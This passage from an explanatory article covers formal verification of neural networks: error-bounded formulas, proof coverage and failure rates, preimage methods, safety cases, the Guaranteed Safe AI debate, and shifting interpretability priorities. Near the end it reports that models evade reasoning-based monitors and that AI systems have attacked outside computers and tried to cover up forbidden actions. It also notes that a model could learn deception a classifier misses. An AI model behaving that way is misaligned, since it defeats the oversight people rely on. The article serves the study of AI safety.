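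Using a replacement model avoids retraining the language model. A transcoder with ReLUs has exact linear regions even if the layer it approximates uses SwiGLU. But SwiGLU multiplies values that depend on the input, and a piecewise linear function can only approximate a product. For the product xy on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3), a single linear piece that is exact at both ends is off by 1 in the middle. Two equal pieces reduce the largest error to 0.25, and ten reduce it to 0.01. High accuracy over a wide range of inputs therefore takes many pieces, and each one makes the replacement harder to interpret.

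The replacement can simplify the explanation, but a verifier still has to analyse the smooth layer directly to bound the replacement's error, as Ladner and Althoff did for GPT-2. Pearce and colleagues similarly object that transcoders depend on a dataset and may perform poorly on unusual inputs.

### Formulas with an error margin

Networks with GELU, SwiGLU or attention don't have exact linear regions, but verifiers can still bound their outputs. Verification can therefore still support a weaker guarantee about an interpretation. If the interpretation is a simple formula, a proof can show that the network's output stays within a stated distance of it.

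The GELU version of the example network illustrates this. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), a bound on the second derivatives proves that the margin y₁ − y₂ is always within 0.02 of

0.66x₁ − 1.37x₂ − 0.11.

The formula's smallest value in the ball is 0.347, so the class is 1 throughout. The ReLU network's formula, 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂, is very similar, and a reader would learn much the same from either. The claims about the taxiing controller in the 2026 verification competition also had this form.

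The ReLU formula, however, came with exact boundaries that followed from the network's weights, while the GELU formula has no natural boundaries. Its error grows gradually, roughly fourfold when the radius doubles, so a person has to choose both the set of inputs and the acceptable error. Black and colleagues hoped that boundaries inside the network would mark where an explanation stops being valid. In a smooth network, the activation pattern doesn't provide such boundaries, though a verifier can test one that someone proposes.

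## What a partial guarantee is worth for safety

Each proof described so far covers only a small ball, the inputs that follow an activation pattern, or one component of a network, and some results are only probabilistic. How much such a partial guarantee adds to safety depends on which failures remain possible and whether anyone is trying to cause them.

### What each limit leaves open

A proof about a perturbation ball rules out every failure inside the ball, including failures too rare for any test to find. This is valuable where small changes happen, such as noise in a camera image, but it does not cover a slightly larger change or a different photograph. For language models, the ball may contain only one real input. The balls that Zhang, Huang and colleagues used would have to be 14 to 33 times wider to reach a second prompt. Someone attacking a chatbot would type a different prompt,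 which the proof does not cover.

An activation pattern can cover inputs that are far apart, and the proof holds for all of them, however an attacker produced them. But the proved pattern for the digit 1 specifies the states of hundreds of neurons, and an attacker can escape the guarantee by switching any one of them. An attacker can also exploit the guarantee by altering an image of a 7 until it follows the pattern for 1, because the network is then certain to label it 1. An unfamiliar input that follows the pattern also gets the label 1, whatever it shows.

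A proof about one layer or circuit bounds what that part does, but later layers may magnify a small error. Suppose a replacement for the neuron v₁₂ in the example network is provably within 0.3 of the real neuron. An error of that size can reduce the margin by 0.12. The class stays the same at the input (1, 0), where the margin is 0.6, but it can become a tie at (2, 0.8), where the margin is only 0.08. An auditor also has to know how sensitive the rest of the network is to the certified part before drawing a conclusion about safety.

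The probability of failure depends on how the inputs arise. If a system fails on one request in a million and handles a billion requests a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, so the failure rate under attack could be far higher, and a change in how people use the system could also raise it. Estimates like the ones Winer hopes to use in training are weaker still, because they are not proven bounds.

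### Coverage and failure rates

The proved pattern for the digit 1 covers 959 of 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84.5%. The network cannot give any of these images another label. The proof does not cover the remaining 176, so on this evidence alone the network could mislabel up to 15.5% of all 1s. That limit is estimated from a sample, and allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence raises it to about 17%.

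Ordinary testing gives a much better bound on the average failure rate. Suppose there were no proof, but the network had correctly classified 1,135 randomly chosen images of a 1. If its true failure rate were 0.26%, the chance of that many successes would be about 5%, so we could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.26%.

An auditor with a proof can skip tests inside the pattern and test only outside it. If 1,135 random images from outside the pattern produced no errors, the failure rate there would be below 0.26%, and the overall rate would be below 15.5% of that, or about 0.04%.

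| Evidence about images of a 1 | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Proof for 84.5% of them, no tests | 15.5% |
| 1,135 clean tests, no proof | 0.26% |
| The proof and 1,135 clean tests outside the pattern | 0.04% |

The first and last lines treat the 84.5% as exact. Without a proof, about 7,300 clean tests would give the same bound as the last line. Collecting and labelling the extra images is usually easier than proving a theorem about a network, so a better average is rarely a good reason to want a proof.

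The proof is more useful against an attacker. A failure rate of 0.04% still allows one misread image in 2,500, and an attacker would look for those images. The proof rules out such images inside the pattern, but the attacker can search outside it. The proof therefore protects the system only if the system treats inputs outside the pattern differently.

### Measuring coverage with preimages

Coverage measured on test images applies only to inputs that resemble them, whereas preimage methods measure coverage geometrically. A preimage method starts with a set of outputs, such as all those that favour class 1, and looks for the inputs that produce them. Most verifiers work in the other direction, starting with a set of inputs and bounding the outputs.

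Finding the exact preimage for a ReLU network can require visiting every linear region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes an under-approximation, which contains only inputs with the desired output, and an over-approximation, which contains all such inputs and possibly others. Each approximation is a collection of non-overlapping polytopes.

The example network shows how this works. The ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) is a square with an area of 1. An ordinary verifier can only reject the claim that the whole square belongs to class 1. A preimage method asks how much of the square does belong to class 1. Linear relaxation shows that everywhere in the square, the margin y₁ − y₂ is

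- at least 0.68x₁ − 1.52x₂ − 0.18, which is positive on 82.6% of the square
- at most 1.28x₁ − 2.32x₂ + 0.32, which is positive on 99.3% of it

So the network assigns between 82.6% and 99.3% of the square to class 1. Splitting the problem narrows this range. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 1 and computing new bounds for each half raises the lower bound to 85.7%. Splitting instead on whether v₂₂ is on or off raises it to 90.5%, which is the exact share.

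Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method repeats such splits, on inputs or on neurons, and can stop at any time with a valid result. It uses the same adjustable slopes and multipliers as α,β-CROWN, but chooses them to enlarge the certified volume instead of improving the worst case. Random samples help the program decide where to split, but the guarantee does not depend on them. Compared with their earlier version, a better rule for choosing which input to split roughly halved the average computing time for the same precision.

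The resulting under-approximation can prove a quantitative property, meaning that at least a share p of an input set leads to the desired output. In one example, a small network assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots, and the property is that it assigns at least 90% of the positions inside the first lot to that lot. For the square above, the first under-approximation is too small to prove a 90% claim, but the one after the split on v₂₂ is large enough. An over-approximation can never prove such a claim, but it can refute one if it covers less than a share p of the input set.

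However, the share of the volume that a guarantee covers can differ from the share of real inputs it covers. The part of the square outside class 1 lies in the upper left corner, and if most real inputs fall there, the network fails on most of them. When a network has many input variables, volume is an even poorer guide to frequency. A box that covers 99% of the range of each of 784 pixels contains 0.04% of the space of images, and nearly all the images in that space are noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have applied their method to image classifiers, but the percentages are easiest to interpret for controllers with a few physical inputs.

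### Declining to answer outside the certified set

A running system can check whether a proof covers each input and decline to answer when none does. The check takes little computation, because the network computes its neurons' states anyway. Gopinath and colleagues built a command for this into Prophecy.

Such a check works best when people define the certified set in terms of the inputs. Suppose a verifier has proved that a collision-avoidance network gives the right advisory for certain ranges of distance, angle and speed. The proof doesn't cover every possible input. But if the system switches to a backup whenever a measurement leaves those ranges, the proof covers every advisory the network gives, as long as the sensors are accurate.

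Activation patterns give weaker protection. A system that answers "7" only when an image follows the proved pattern for 7 can still misread a 1 that someone has altered to follow that pattern. This attack may be much harder, since the altered image has to set many neurons correctly, but nobody has proved it impossible.

Low coverage also makes such a system less useful. On test images of handwritten digits, Prophecy's rule for correctly classified 5s was always right, and it covered 78% of them. Its rule for 2s covered only 18%, and about 5% of the images that matched it were not correctly classified 2s. A system that relied on the second rule would decline about four out of five 2s and still make mistakes, because Gopinath and colleagues had not fully proved that rule. Attackers can also send inputs that they know the system will decline, so the backup has to be safe even when it takes over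 often.

### Safety cases and false explanations

In some industries, developers have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A partial guarantee can support one step of that argument. For the taxiing controller in the 2026 verification competition, the argument might have four steps:

1. The network's steering stays close to a simple formula.
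2. Steering by that formula keeps the aircraft on the runway.
3. Real camera images resemble the ones in the proof.
4. The software on the aircraft computes the same function as the network in the proof.

The verifier proves only the first of the four steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be an 81% chance that all four were true. Proving the first step would raise this to 86%. More verification of the network would not raise it further, so the developer should work on the other three steps.

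A safety case also has to convince people who did not write it. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one when models are updated often, because even a small change to the weights can invalidate a proof.

Guarantees with little coverage are more useful for testing explanations. If researchers claim that a circuit explains a behaviour, one counterexample near an ordinary input shows that the claim is too strong. More than half of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits failed such a test. Different tests can expose different faults. On 30 texts whose last word repeats the first, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that only ten of the twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer passed all three of their attention tests,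 although all twelve had looked sound on single inputs. Of the other two, one reliably gave enough weight to the chosen words, but the word it attended to most could change. The other kept the same most-attended word, but how concentrated its attention was could change.

A failed proof is weaker evidence against a claim than a counterexample, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Certificates can also guide pruning, but only if researchers understand the task well enough to interpret them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used certificates this way to remove an attention head from a small model.

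### Properties without a specification

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people want a system to have, the specification meant to state them exactly, the implementation meant to satisfy that specification, and the implementation's behavior in the real world. A proof can close the gap between the specification and a mathematical model of the implementation, but the other gaps remain.

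The first gap is wide for honesty. To specify honesty, researchers would have to define what a model believes in terms of its internal numbers, what its text asserts, and when the two agree, and nobody has such definitions. An auditor could instead train a small classifier to detect deception from the model's activations, then try to prove that its score stays below a threshold. The proof would cover only the classifier's score, so it would not rule out any kinds of deception that the classifier misses. A model trained to keep the score low might learn those kinds.

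Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they cannot write down what "safe" means. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A narrower rule, such as requiring machines to reject sequences on a list of known pathogens, is easy to specify but does not cover unknown pathogens.

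This objection does not apply to every safety property. "The model never outputs this password" and "the program never calls this function" are exact specifications, and the difficulty is proving them over enough inputs. But many of the failures that worry safety researchers, such as deception and manipulation, are harder to specify exactly, as honesty is.

### The verified network and the one that runs

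Even with a good specification, a proof may not apply to the program that people use. Szász and colleagues created networks that misled every verifier they tested. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but on only 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

Batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. Running the verifier at higher precision does not solve this problem, because it more closely describes the network as it would behave in exact arithmetic, and the network in use rounds its results.

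A verifier can be sound for the deployed network if the computer always adds in the same order, with the same precision and rounding, and the verifier follows the same steps. On parallel hardware the order often varies, so the verifier would have to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

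In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny. If a proved margin is 0.08 and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the conclusion still holds. But someone has to prove the 0.001 bound for the actual weights and hardware, especially if the network's supplier might be dishonest. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one example of ongoing research on this problem.

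A related concern is that the verifier itself may contain a mistake. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers should output certificates made of exact fractions, which a much simpler program can check. Take the earlier proof that the example network chooses class 1 when x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 0.8 and both first-layer neurons are on. A counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

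- 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ ≤ 0, because class 1 does not win
- −x₁ ≤ −2
- x₂ ≤ 0.8

Multiplying the three constraints by 1, 3/5 and 7/5 and adding the results cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −2/25. This is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The three multipliers form a Farkas certificate. Finding them may take a complicated program, but anyone can check them with a few multiplications and additions.

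Gokavarapu proved that such a certificate never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers when the constraints have d variables, so three are enough here, where d is 2. A full branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for every case it closes, and there can be hundreds of thousands of cases.

Rational certificates address doubts about the verifier, but they apply only to a network that computes with exact numbers, so they would not have exposed the networks of Szász and colleagues. A buyer who trusts neither the supplier nor the verifier needs both a certificate and a bound on the rounding errors.

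### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using proofs in AI safety, and it does not require anyone to understand a network's internals. It would place a checking system with three parts between a powerful AI and the world. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its outputs, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. The verifier can produce a proof that the AI meets the specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not.

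This avoids the difficulties with regions, neurons and circuits, but it requires a model of the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of rules a proof would need, and that engineers could not measure the starting conditions well enough. Dickson points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software, not the landing. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

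*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter's reply, argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less precise than a prediction of 37.2 degrees, but it is more likely to be right and may be enough for the safety argument. The reply also argues that there are options between complete certainty and rough estimates, such as proven limits on a probability and weaker results that guarantee a correct limit only if the computation runs for long enough.

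Critics also say that any guarantees would cover only short periods. One reply is that short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. The system then only has to prove that the backup could still restore safety after the AI's next step or two. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over immediately. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the world model and switches to the backup if they disagree.

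The reply is right that a useful model can leave details open, but that doesn't show anyone can build one for a complicated environment. A model that allows every outcome is correct, but no plan would pass a check against it. Loose bounds on neurons cause the same problem in verification, and people and societies are much harder to bound than neurons. In one of the author's own examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat most human opponents, but the approximation had no proven limit on its error.

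One reader of the reply asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which a proof that an AI will not manipulate people would seem to require. Another called the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible" but supported the monitors, adding that they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last claim is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, and the monitors check for signs that it is not.

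The main effort to put the proposal into practice has been the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple launched it to demonstrate the approach and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme was dropping a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs.

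In May 2026, Ammann, who was by then the programme's director, wrote that timely international agreement on such checks had become less likely. The programme now focuses on using AI to produce software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

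The new plan avoids some of the critics' objections. A firewall has a much clearer specification than "do no harm", and a proof checker can reject faulty code whatever the AI that wrote it intended. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on making AI itself safe. Learned systems will still do some tasks better than ordinary programs, and anyone can turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

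Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Some of the control systems in the programme also contain neural networks. For these, Ammann proposes training a second network to produce a certificate, such as a quantity that falls at every step until the system is stable, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless, but checking a proposed one is much easier. A certificate that passes the check would prove that the controller is stable without explaining how it works.

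### Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability researchers have also moved away from seeking the complete accounts of a network that verifiers might one day have certified. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda and colleagues announced.

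According to Lindsey, Anthropic wants monitors that read a model's internal activations because developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

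The new priorities make a full explanation with a full proof less likely soon, because fewer people are working on the explanation. Some partial guarantees are still possible. A monitor can be a small classifier that reads a few of a large model's internal numbers, and verifiers have already found many weaknesses in classifiers of that size. Verifiers could not show, however, that those numbers reflect the model's reasoning.

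Local guarantees may suit incident investigations better than they suit most other safety work, because an investigation concerns one recorded episode. If an investigator concludes that an internal feature caused a harmful action, a verifier could in principle test whether that conclusion holds for every small variation of the recorded state. But methods for certifying a model's internal behaviour are already slow on GPT-2 medium, and the models involved in these incidents are far larger.
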